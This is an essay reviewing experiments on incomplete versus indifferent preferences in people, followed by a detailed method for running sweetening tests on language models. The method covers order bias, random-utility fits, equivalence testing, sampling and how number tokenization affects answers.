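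Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, varied the size of the improvement. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) reports that subjects could choose a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents, choose a lottery with known odds, or let a random device pick between the two. The lottery's odds changed from question to question. Each increase in these odds is a sweetener that everybody should want, since it raises the chance of winning the same prize. Someone who is indifferent between the urn and a 50 percent lottery should therefore pick the lottery at 55 percent. Yet about half of the subjects used the random device more than once.

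A person with complete preferences might still do this if she likes to mix the two bets to protect herself against uncertainty. The first experiment ruled out complete preferences only if they also satisfy Certainty Independence, an axiom which implies that mixing two options with the same sure prospect never changes their order. Cettolin and Riedl therefore ran a second experiment that charged participants a small amount to use the random device. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of those who had used it repeatedly were never willing to pay, and about a third always were.

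Cettolin and Riedl took the refusals to pay as evidence of incomplete preferences. A person with complete preferences can be indifferent at no more than one set of odds, so if she also mixes at other odds, she must prefer mixing and should pay a little for it. A person who does not rank the options may mix without seeing any advantage in it. An abstract of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* adds that choice mistakes and intransitive indifference do not explain the pattern. The argument depends on a low enough fee, because someone might prefer mixing but value it at less than the fee.

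### Paying to randomize

Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Paying for randomization and indecisiveness*, drew the opposite inference and took willingness to pay as the sign of incomplete preferences. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other, the receiver, accepts or rejects. If the receiver rejects, neither gets anything. A receiver offered €5 may want the money but resent the unequal split.

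The experiment had 192 subjects, 96 of them receivers. Each receiver first accepted or rejected every possible offer from €0 to €10. She then went through the offers again and could choose a probability of accepting each one, in steps of 10 percentage points. Finally, the researchers picked one pair of possible proposals and asked how much she would pay, up to €2, to use her chosen probability instead of her yes-or-no answer.

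An indifferent person has no reason to pay to randomize, and should be indifferent at no more than one offer. But 83 of the 96 receivers randomized at two or more offers. Of the 47 receivers who had chosen to randomize at the unequal offer the researchers picked, 31 were willing to pay to do so.

| Chosen probability of accepting | Receivers | Willing to pay something | Median price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
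| 0.1 to 0.3 | 19 | 13 | €0.20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 | €0.80 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 18 | 9 | €0.10 |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 4 | Would not randomize even for free |

The last row is a useful control because it suggests that people were not just naming a price to please the experimenters. But the groups are small, and the €0.80 figure comes from ten people.

Ong and Qiu explain the payments with a model in which the receiver scores each option for money and for fairness, then judges it by the lower score. In their example, accepting the offer gets 5 for money and 0 for fairness, and rejecting it gets 0 for money and 5 for fairness, so the lower score is 0 either way. A fifty-fifty chance of accepting or rejecting gets 2.5 for both money and fairness, so she will pay for that chance.

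The two studies therefore interpret payment differently. Ong and Qiu assume that a person with incomplete preferences chooses cautiously and so benefits from randomizing, whereas Cettolin and Riedl assume that she has no reason to pay for it. Both studies can rule out ordinary indifference in people who randomize repeatedly, but charging a price for randomizing cannot alone distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomizing. The cautious rule of judging each option by its lower score ranks every option, so a person with complete preferences that follow this rule would behave identically. A receiver might also see a 50 percent chance of rejection as a suitably mild punishment for a mildly unfair offer.

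### Paying to postpone

Costa-Gomes and colleagues had people choose among five headsets with similar prices but different features. Over two experiments, 128 subjects had to choose from every menu, while another 154 could select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one menu for each subject, who then had to make a final choice from it. One subject in four won the chosen headset. Winners who had postponed that choice lost £1 of their £7 endowment in the first experiment and £0.50 of £8 in the second.

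About 35 percent of those who could postpone did so at least once, and this group postponed at about 12 menus on average. An indifferent person should have picked any headset and saved the fee. The subjects who could postpone were also more consistent when they did choose. Of these subjects, 71 percent had no cycles in their choices, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose every time. This fits the idea that forcing people to choose without a ranking produces some of their inconsistency. The results of a personality questionnaire also fit this idea. Among subjects who had to choose, 47 percent of the most indecisive third had no cycles, compared with 70 percent of the least indecisive third. Among subjects who could postpone, the figures were 78 and 72 percent.

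Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that postponing a choice does not by itself show that a subject's preferences are incomplete. In the first experiment, subjects could try on the headsets before the final choice, so they may have paid the fee to learn more about them. Subjects in the second experiment could not try them on and postponed about as often, which makes that explanation less likely. But winners in the second experiment who changed an earlier choice lost £6, so someone with a complete ranking who thought she might change her mind could sensibly pay £0.50 to keep her options open.

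The first experiment also included menus with only one headset, where paying to postpone makes no sense, yet 58 subjects did so at least once. The researchers excluded them from the main analysis, which left 86 people who could postpone. The main results held with these subjects included, but so many of them postponed that some people probably use such an option for reasons unrelated to comparing the goods.

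### How common incompleteness is

Nielsen and Rigotti ran an online experiment, with over 1,300 subjects in total, in which people compared simple monetary lotteries. One lottery, for example, paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day on a future date was a verb and $14 if it was not. Subjects could choose a lottery, report indifference or, if they could not rank the two, answer "don't know". The researchers used each person's rankings to estimate her preferences, predicted her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that prediction. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate, so people had a reason to give that answer when a guess might make the estimate less accurate.

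In the main sample, 39 percent of subjects said at least once that they could not rank two lotteries, but this answer came up in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. The subjects who gave it did so in about 7 percent of their comparisons. In a version with more complex and ambiguous options, 76 percent of subjects gave the answer at least once. Unknown odds do not seem to be the main cause, since the share was the same when the researchers told people the probabilities.

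Nielsen and Rigotti also asked the same questions without the "don't know" option. In that version, 95 percent of subjects reversed at least one earlier stated preference, which the paper calls indirectly revealed incompleteness. That figure is a weak estimate of how many people lack a ranking, because a single mistake over many questions is enough for someone to be counted. It is more persuasive that the questions with the most reversals also tended to be those that other people said they could not answer.

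Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme does not strictly reward honest answers, and that subjects who prefer to randomize cannot train the algorithm to randomize for them. The 3 percent figure also depends on which lotteries people compare. A sweetening test starts from pairs that the subject finds close, where missing rankings are probably more common.

Other studies find a lot of indifference. In *Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida 2021), 214 subjects chose among four paid tasks: addition, spell-checking, copying and memory. Subjects could select several tasks, and the computer picked one of them at random. They made each choice once without a bonus and once with a bonus of up to 1 cent for selecting more tasks. A person who strictly prefers one task by more than the bonus is worth should select only that one, while an indifferent person should select all her favourites.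 Subjects selected more than one task in 54 percent of choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain more of the data than ordinary indifference did.

Bouacida notes that most earlier designs made it costly to select several options, so they could miss indifferent people. His own bonus may likewise miss incomparability, because someone with no ranking of two tasks may also take the extra money. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) gave 138 subjects menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20. The choices of 100 subjects came reasonably close to a complete ranking, and 83 of those rankings included at least one tie.

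### When one option is plainly better

Duffy and Smith's line-length experiment shows how easily a tester could mistake thick indifference for incomparability. The lines differed only in length, which anyone can compare, each extra pixel was worth about 33 cents, and the researchers told everyone that one line was always longer. Even so, 92 of the 113 subjects left at least one choice to the computer's coin flip.

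When the longer line was worth 33 cents more, people used the coin in 105 of 565 trials. When it was worth $2.33 more, they used it in 85. They used it in 12 trials even when the longer line paid $10 and the shorter one paid nothing. Use of the coin was associated with risk aversion and with beliefs about how favourable the flip would be. In a sweetening test, the same people might ignore a bonus for reasons unrelated to conflicting values.

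Response times do not solve this problem, because a slow response may indicate a difficult comparison without showing that the person has no ranking. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people were slowest when they said they could not rank two lotteries, and Ong and Qiu's receivers took longer over offers near the point where they switched from rejecting to accepting. But Duffy and Smith's subjects also took longer when they chose the coin than when they picked the shorter line.

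Halevy and colleagues tried to separate indifference, hedging and incompleteness in one experiment. Subjects could bet on which of two shapes was larger, or mix the two bets. For each bet, subjects reported the chance of winning at which a lottery for the same prize would be as good as the bet. They could give a range instead of a single number. If the researchers drew a lottery whose chance of winning fell inside that range, the subject received either the bet or the lottery with equal probability.

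A subject with ordinary beliefs about probability should give a single number for each bet, and the two numbers should add up to 100 percent. She should mix the bets only if both numbers are 50 percent. A liking for hedging allows more patterns, but not all of them. In one example from the paper, a subject reports a range of 45 to 55 percent for each bet. A liking for hedging cannot explain this, as the following argument shows.

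1. Take a lottery with a 54 percent chance of winning, which is inside both ranges. She has accepted an even mixture of this lottery and the bet on the left shape instead of the lottery alone. She has done the same with the bet on the right shape.
2. If her preferences are complete and transitive and she likes hedging, an even mixture of those two mixtures should also be at least as good as the lottery.
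3. An even mixture of the left and right bets wins exactly half the time. The combined mixture therefore wins with probability (0.50 + 0.54) / 2 = 0.52.
4. She would then rank a 52 percent chance of the prize at least as high as a 54 percent chance, which is absurd.

Many choices in the experiment fitted ordinary beliefs about probability. Those that did not were often inconsistent with even a very general class of complete preferences that allows for hedging. Halevy and colleagues conclude that some people could not rank the bets, and they argue that confusion, random slips and unstable preferences do not explain the results. This is probably the best evidence that incompleteness is distinct from indifference and hedging. But the experiment concerns beliefs about which shape is larger, and everyone wants to win the prize. A person choosing between two careers may know all the facts and still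 be unable to weigh money against interesting work.

### Safeguards for a sweetening test

These experiments suggest several precautions, the most obvious of which is to use real stakes. Experimenters usually pick one answer at random and pay according to it, which keeps the experiment affordable but lowers the stakes of each answer. In the second headset experiment, a subject had a one-in-four chance of winning, and each of the 26 menus was equally likely to count, so postponing one choice cost her about half a penny on average. These odds reduced the value of choosing the right headset by the same factor, but thinking about the choice still took as much effort.

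A tester also needs to know that the subject wants the bonus. A higher chance of winning the same prize meets this need better than a discount, which a quarter of Reuter and Messerli's participants ignored in both comparisons. Their control group shows that the dominance check should not always come after the comparison between A+ and B, so a tester can vary the order or give the check on its own.

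Using several bonus sizes makes it easier to detect a threshold. If people ignore a bonus of €0.20 but almost all respond to one of €0.50, a tester who used only €0.20 might infer incomparability when the bonus was just too small to matter. The tester should also include a bonus of zero, to show how often people choose each option without one. The same amounts can be used in a positive control, such as a choice between two almost equal lines with a cash bonus on one. This would show whether people who tend to leave such choices to a coin still respond to money they can see.

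## Running a sweetening test on a language model

A person in a sweetening test can win a headset or keep some extra money, but a language model gains nothing from either option, so its answers may not be choices.

### Whether the test applies

The 2026 version of *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) discusses a model that has to pick between a trip to Lisbon and a trip to Barcelona. Wang argues that the model "role-plays a decision-maker" by predicting which tokens come next, and that it has no aims of its own, such as drinking good wine or saving money, against which to weigh the cities.

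Wang also argues that the test would fail even if models did make choices, because people identify incomparability by reflecting on concepts and values, and choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish it from equality or uncertainty. Economic studies of language models don't help either, because they assume that the model either prefers one option or is indifferent.

The first argument limits what a result means, but the test can still produce one. Suppose a model picks 11 scholarships over 10 almost every time, yet picks 11 scholarships over a restored wetland hardly more often than it picks 10 scholarships over the wetland. This is a fact about the model's answers whether or not the model cares about education, and it matters to anyone who plans to let the model rank grant proposals. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young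 (2026) use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves as if some ordering had produced its choices.

The second argument seems right about uncertainty but too strong about equality. A sweetening test can rule out exact equality if every comparison is equally noisy, but not if unlike options are harder to compare. Wang is therefore right that behaviour doesn't settle the matter.

Wang sketches a system for which the answer would be clearer, based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible rankings. It has several reward models that each weight the objectives slightly differently, and it prefers one option to another only if all of them rank that option higher. If it stayed undecided after a small improvement to one option, its builder could inspect the weights to see why. Building such a system would be a good way to check that a sweetening procedure finds incomparability where it is known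 to exist, though testing a language model doesn't require it.

### Asking the model directly

Instead of running a sweetening test, a tester could ask the model whether it can rank two options. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 percent of the answers were one of these two. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o valued the lives equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but ranked the countries when it had none.

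Such neutral answers are hard to interpret. Developers train models to be tactful about sensitive subjects, so a model may say "it depends" about options that it would consistently choose between. Models can also rank options when they have no basis for doing so. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on preference lists that left some comparisons open. When asked about those comparisons, the models almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide".

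### Forced choices and fitted utilities

The usual alternative is to force a choice, as Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and showed them to 23 models in pairs labelled A and B. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with one letter. In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two options and pooled the answers from both orders.

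They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. Like the logistic rule, it gives each outcome a mean utility, μ, and adds random noise, but the noise is normally distributed and each outcome has its own variance, σ²:

p(X over Y) = Φ((μ(X) − μ(Y)) / √(σ²(X) + σ²(Y)))

The function Φ turns the gap between the means, measured in units of noise, into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.84 and a gap of 2 gives 0.98.

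*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices held back for testing.

A good fit is not evidence of complete preferences, because the method assumes them. It gives every outcome a mean, so every pair comes out as tied or ranked, and no setting of μ and σ² represents a missing ranking. If a model can't rank two outcomes, the fit will give them similar means or a large variance, and the pair will look like a near-tie. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the forced choice, which records an answer the same way whether the model was decisive or indecisive.

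Mazeika and colleagues recognise that an agent's preferences could have gaps, but they use how confidently a model chooses as a proxy for completeness. They found that larger models were more confident and took this as a sign of growing completeness. The proxy can mislead in both directions, because an indifferent agent has complete preferences but may split its choices evenly, and an agent with no ranking may still choose consistently. The "completeness index" in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is instead the probability that the model's answer is one of the options on offer, so a model that always replied "A" would get a perfect score.

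### The procedure

The tester first needs near-tied base pairs, which may be scarce. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found in *Incoherent Values?* that most choice probabilities were close to 0 or 1. One way to find near-ties is to vary a quantity. If the model chooses a wetland over 3 scholarships but chooses 50 scholarships over the wetland, some number in between should bring the choice probability close to 0.50.

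The experimenter should then retest the chosen pairs with fresh trials. A pair with a true choice probability of 0.70 has about a 10% chance of splitting five to five in ten trials, so someone who screens hundreds of pairs and keeps the closest will collect many that looked tied only by luck.

The next step is to choose a sweetener. The safest choice is more of something that A already contains, with the rest of the wording unchanged, such as 11 scholarships instead of 10. Adding a sentence about a scholarship dinner would make the description longer and introduce something new, and either change might affect the answer.

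Next, the tester checks dominance by having the model choose between A+ and A, in both orders. If it doesn't choose A+ nearly every time, she needs a clearer or larger sweetener before continuing. She also needs a positive control, because a model can choose the option with 11 over the one with 10 when the descriptions are otherwise identical, even if the number has no effect on its choices elsewhere.

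She can now ask the model to compare A+ with B, using the same wording as for A and B. Each question should start a new conversation, so that the model doesn't adjust its answer to match an earlier one.

Then she improves B instead, for example by making the wetland slightly larger, and runs a separate dominance check for B+ against B. As with human subjects, this can expose a small hidden lead for B, and it rules out a single fixed threshold.

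Finally, she enlarges the sweetener until the choice changes, for instance by offering 12, 15, 20 and 30 scholarships. If the model chooses 30 scholarships over the wetland, it does use the number when the wetland is the alternative. The intermediate amounts show how large an increase is needed to change the choice. If no number of scholarships changes it, the model may be ignoring the number altogether, or the pair may be one of the huge-improvement cases that Andreou examines.

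### Models that always pick the first option

Some models choose by position. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, always preferred the first option. If a tester tries to remove this bias by showing such a model both orders and averaging the results, every comparison comes out at 0.50, which looks like a tie.

The table gives the choice probability when the first-named option comes first, then when it comes second, then the average.

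| Comparison | Always picks the first option | Picks the first option only when the options are unlike | Chooses at random when the options are unlike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 1.00, 0.00: average 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00: average 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50: average 0.50 |
| A+ over A | 1.00, 0.00: average 0.50 | 1.00, 1.00: average 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00: average 1.00 |
| A+ over B | 1.00, 0.00: average 0.50 | 1.00, 0.00: average 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50: average 0.50 |

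The model in the first column fails the dominance check, which any model that reads the options should pass by picking A+ over A in both orders. The model in the second column passes the check and has the same averages as a model that chooses at random between scholarships and wetlands. The tester has to look at each order separately to tell those two apart.

GPT-4o behaved like the model in the second column. When Mazeika and colleagues asked it to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that always picking A is a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a neutral answer. As further evidence, they found that utilities fitted to the average of both orders predicted held-out choices much better.

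The car example shows that GPT-4o was reading the options, but it doesn't show that the model was exactly indifferent. An agent indifferent at $3,000 would prefer the money at any higher sum. If GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $2,900, it would be insensitive to sweetening. Mazeika and colleagues give results for only three sums, which are too far apart to distinguish indifference from insensitivity to sweetening.

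Always answering with the same letter can also hide a model's definite leaning. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, with 20 trials in each order. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, so its rate of choosing each option averaged exactly 0.50 across the two orders. Its most common letter was the same in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, or 61 percent. Coin flips would give about 34 percent, because the most common letters would match about half the time when neither order had a tie, and ties don't count as matches. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its letter on all 18.

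Won and colleagues then let the models reason before answering. The share of dilemmas with a repeated letter fell to 22 percent for both Opus and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's choices became much more one-sided. If the fixed letter had always meant indifference, the choices should have stayed near 0.50. Won and colleagues argue that a tester can't interpret a reading near 0.50 without first excluding a fixed letter, and that failing to detect one is not enough to exclude it. They don't claim that the reasoned answers reveal the models' true values.

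Order bias also varies with the question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* reports little or no order bias in GPT-4o, even though that model answered "A" twice when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. A tester therefore has to measure the bias on her own pairs. She can also use random labels, as Chawla and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

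A weaker bias distorts the averages without fixing them at 0.50. Suppose that the model's utilities give A+ log-odds of 3.48 over A, and that coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds. A+ then wins with probability 0.996 when it comes first and 0.81 when it comes second, for an average of 0.91. Without the bias the probability would be 0.97. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities solves the problem, because (5.48 + 1.48) / 2 is 3.48 again. (This doesn't work if one option wins every trial, because the log-odds are then infinite.)

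### A worked example

In this invented example, A is 10 university scholarships, B is a restored wetland and A+ is 11 scholarships. A tester collects 200 answers for each comparison, half with the options in each order, and finds no order bias.

| Comparison | Wins out of 200 | Choice probability | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 104 | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.59 |
| A+ over A | 194 | 0.97 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
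| A+ over B | 110 | 0.55 | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| 30 scholarships over B | 180 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

If utilities are fixed and noise is equal, the benchmark is that log-odds add, which implies a much higher probability of choosing A+ over B. The log-odds are 3.48 for A+ over A and 0.08 for A over B, and their sum, 3.56, corresponds to a probability of 0.97. Sampling error can't explain the gap. Even if the true probabilities for A+ over A and A over B were at the bottom of their intervals, the prediction would be 0.92, far above 0.62.

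The last row shows that the number of scholarships affects the choice when the wetland is the alternative. Twenty extra scholarships raise the choice probability by 38 points, while one raises it by 3.

It would be tempting to conclude that the model has no ranking of scholarships and wetlands. But a random-utility fit of the kind used in *Utility Engineering* can reproduce all four results with a complete ranking, because it allows each outcome to have its own variance. These values work:

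| Outcome | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 scholarships (A) | 0 | 0.38 |
| 11 scholarships (A+) | 1 | 0.38 |
| 30 scholarships | 16.3 | 0.38 |
| Restored wetland (B) | −0.66 | 13.2 |

On this fit, the model ranks 10 scholarships slightly above the wetland, but its valuation of the wetland varies so much from trial to trial that adding one more scholarship hardly changes its choices.

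Improving B tests this explanation. Suppose the model picks a slightly larger wetland, B+, over the original in 97 percent of trials. Since B's utility varies so much, B+ could win that often only if its mean utility were at least 25 units higher than B's. A's utility hardly varies, so B+ would then have to beat A in at least about 97 percent of trials. If B+ beat A only 55 percent of the time, no set of means and variances with independent noise could fit all the results. The tester would still have to consider that unlike options might be harder to compare.

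The four results also fit a mixture of complete rankings, since 0.97 + 0.52 − 0.55 is 0.94, which is below the limit of 1. Chawla and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for language models. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks and measured how far the choice probabilities fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. In the scholarship example, strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A+ over B) to be at least 0.97. In nearly every case, the shortfalls were too large for a single ranking with the same noise for every option. A mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better.

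Two of the four tasks had correct answers, such as which of two American cities has more people. Population sizes can always be compared, yet violations of strong stochastic transitivity appeared in these tasks too. Such a violation is therefore weak evidence of incomparability by itself. A tester could run the same analysis on factual questions and check whether the violations are larger when the model has to compare values.

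### When "no significant change" is not "no change"

In the scholarship example, the sweetener raised the probability of choosing the scholarship over the wetland from 0.52 to 0.55. The standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or about 0.05, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the shift runs from −7 to +13 percentage points.

The interval includes zero, so the shift is not statistically significant. But it also includes a rise of 13 points, which would be a real response to the sweetener. If the true shift were 10 points, an experiment of this size would miss it about half the time, and a smaller one would miss it more often. With 20 trials per comparison, even a jump from 10 wins to 15 would not be significant, so a careless tester could wrongly conclude that a model is insensitive to sweetening because they collected too little data.

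An equivalence test avoids this by requiring evidence that little has changed. Before collecting data, the tester chooses a margin, the largest shift she will treat as negligible. With a margin of 10 percentage points, she must reject both the hypothesis that the choice probability rose by at least 10 points and the hypothesis that it fell by at least 10. Testing each at the 5 percent level is equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

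Here that interval runs from −5 to +11 points, so the test fails. The tester can conclude that the model responded far less than additive log-odds predict, but not that the shift was smaller than 10 points.

To find out how many trials she needs, she can assume that the true shift is zero and ask for an 80 percent chance of passing. For choice probabilities near 0.50, the number per comparison is:

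n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 430

The first number in brackets comes from the 5 percent level and the second from the 80 percent chance. With 200 trials, the chance of passing would be about 28 percent. If the true shift were 3 points, she would need about 630 trials. A stricter margin of 5 points would require about 1,700 trials even with no true shift, since halving the margin quadruples the number of trials needed.

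A 10-point margin seems reasonable here because the benchmark predicts a 45-point shift. It would be far too wide for a sweetener that the model barely detects, because the predicted shift might then be no larger than the margin.

### What counts as a trial

These calculations assume independent trials, and repeating a question doesn't always provide them. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.51 and "B" 0.49, 100 repeats at a temperature of zero will produce "A" essentially every time. The repeats add no information to the first answer, but a tester who counts them as 100 trials will report a choice probability of 1.00 with a tiny margin of error.

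Temperature zero also makes near-ties hard to find. With one wording shown in both orders, the average can only be 0, 0.50 or 1, apart from small irregularities in the software. It is 0.50 only when the model picks the same position twice, so a tie at temperature zero is almost always an order effect. Ajayi and colleagues used ten trials per order at this setting, which may partly explain why they saw so few probabilities near one half.

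Mazeika and colleagues instead sampled at a temperature of 1. A tester who can see the token probabilities doesn't need to sample unless the model reasons before it answers. If it does, the probability of the final letter depends on that reasoning, so she has to sample whole replies.

A tester should also report how many times the model refuses to choose, because refusals may be the replies that most resemble a missing preference. When Won and colleagues questioned Opus 4.8 directly through Anthropic's programming interface, it declined to give a letter in 74 of 720 trials, sometimes because a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation. Adding a general system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the question, eliminated the refusals but also moved the model's choice probabilities by 17 points on average. The tester should therefore use the same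 system prompt in every comparison, or the effect of a changed prompt could be mistaken for a response to the sweetener.

Even at a temperature of 1, 200 answers to a single wording give a precise estimate for that wording only. Suppose the tester uses 20 wordings with 10 answers each, and answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 answers are then equivalent to 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54 independent trials, and the 95 percent interval for the shift widens from about ±10 points to ±19. Using the same wordings for both comparisons and measuring the shift within each wording should recover some of this precision. Without that adjustment, the tester would need about 1,600 answers per comparison to match 430 independent trials.

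## Numeracy, tokenization and the size of the improvement

In the scholarship example, adding an eleventh scholarship raised the probability of choosing A over the wetland only from 0.52 to 0.55. The model may have no ranking of scholarships and wetlands, or it may not have used the difference between 10 and 11. To tell these explanations apart, a tester needs to know something about how language models process numbers.

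### How a tokenizer splits a number

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Early tokenizers built their vocabularies by repeatedly merging the pieces of text that most often occurred side by side, which gave odd results for numbers. In GPT-3's vocabulary, for example, 710 could have its own token while 711 did not (Singh and Strouse 2024, *Tokenization counts*).

Many developers now use a fixed rule instead. The table shows three common ones, with a dot between tokens.

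| Text | One digit per token | Groups of three from the left | Groups of three from the right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 9 · 9 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 1 · 0 · 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1000 | 1 · 0 · 0 · 0 | 100 · 0 | 1 · 000 |
| 1,000 | 1 · , · 0 · 0 · 0 | 1 · , · 000 | 1 · , · 000 |

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, but *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for two Claude models, measured in September 2026, that are consistent with grouping digits in threes from the left. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that groups digits from the right, so that each token always covers the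 same place values.

A small change in a number's value can therefore greatly change how it is tokenized. Going from 99 to 100 adds a token under the one-digit rule, and going from 999 to 1000 adds one under all three. Conversely, 1000 and 1,000 have the same value, but under the left-to-right rule the first begins with the token "100" and the second with "1".

Singh and Strouse showed that such differences can matter. GPT-3.5 solved 75.6 percent of addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers when the digits were unbroken, and 97.8 percent when commas forced the groups to start from the right. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the improvement came from the grouping and not from the familiar look of the numbers. GPT-4 improved from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. These were 2023 models, and the larger ones already overcame the effect better than the smaller ones. A tester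 has no reason to think that a current model misreads 1000, but 1000 and 1,000 are still different inputs.

### What models represent about size

As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers study hidden states by fitting simple formulas, called probes, to read some property from them, such as the size of a number in the text.

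*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argued that models represent numbers digit by digit. Probes recovered all the digits of a number about nine times out of ten in two small models, but a probe for the whole value succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. When Llama 3 8B compared two numbers that differed in only one digit, it erred on 6 percent of pairs that differed in the units, 3 percent for the tens and 8 percent for the hundreds. Numbers hundreds apart were no easier to compare than numbers a few units apart.

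Other work finds that models also represent approximate size. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between hidden states for numbers from 1 to 1,000 in small models and found that they followed a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 11 are as far apart as 100 and 110. Size on this scale explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in the distances, and the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. Llama 3 8B needed a difference of roughly 20 percent to pick the larger of two quantities reliably when their formats differed, as with "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", whereas adding an eleventh scholarship to ten is an increase of only 10 percent. Mistral 7B, the other main model, showed no comparable threshold even though its hidden states followed the same scale, so a tester can't infer a model's behaviour from its hidden states.

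A number's digits and its size can also interfere with each other. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked models for a test tube with a concentration of 785 parts per million and offered them 685 or 791. The closer value is 791, but 685 shares more digits with the target. On three-digit problems like this one, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 37 percent of the time and GPT-4o only 0.02 percent. Because error rates differ this much between models, a tester has to check her own model for the mistake.

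Adding a digit may have another effect. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli found that numbers on either side of 10 or 100 were further apart in the hidden states of six small models than their values would predict. There was little or no such gap at 15 and 150. The gap appeared even in Llama 3, which encodes 99 and 100 as one token each, so an extra token is not the only possible cause.

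### Two opposite errors

These findings suggest two ways to misread a sweetening test. If the model does not use the extra unit, it chooses A+ over B no more often than it chooses A over B, and the tester may conclude that it finds the options incomparable. If the model instead responds to a round number or an added digit, its choice may change for a reason unrelated to value, and the tester may conclude that it prefers A+.

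Language models produce a lot of round numbers. *One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that when models in the GPT-5.4 family gave investment advice, 89 to 97 percent of the percentages they recommended were multiples of 5, compared with the 20 percent expected from an even spread. The models were writing these numbers rather than choosing between options, so it is only a guess that they also prefer options with round numbers.

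If a model's choices are affected by round numbers or the number of digits, the result of a sweetening test depends on more than the size of the sweetener. Going from 9 scholarships to 10 adds a scholarship and a digit, and also makes the number round. Going from 10 to 11 adds a scholarship but loses the round number. Those two effects could cancel, so that a model that does rank the options looks insensitive to the improvement. A tester can check for this by repeating the test with 11 and 12 scholarships, since both numbers have two digits and neither is round.

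### Why the dominance check is not enough

A model can pass the dominance check by choosing the larger numeral. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found small models using similar shortcuts on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For close pairs, which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together explained 76 percent of the variation in how strongly one Qwen model favoured an answer, while the true difference in length explained 2 percent.

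A model may also have information it does not use. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports that language models compare two numbers in the same notation without error. But when one number was in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580, seven small open models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time, although a probe could read the right answer from their hidden states in more than 90 percent of cases. GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered correctly 94 percent of the time.

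Each question starts a new conversation, so when the model compares A+ with the wetland, the prompt mentions 11 scholarships but not the original 10. This makes the improvement harder for the model to take into account. It will favour A+ more than A only if it values 11 scholarships more highly than 10 without seeing the two numbers together.

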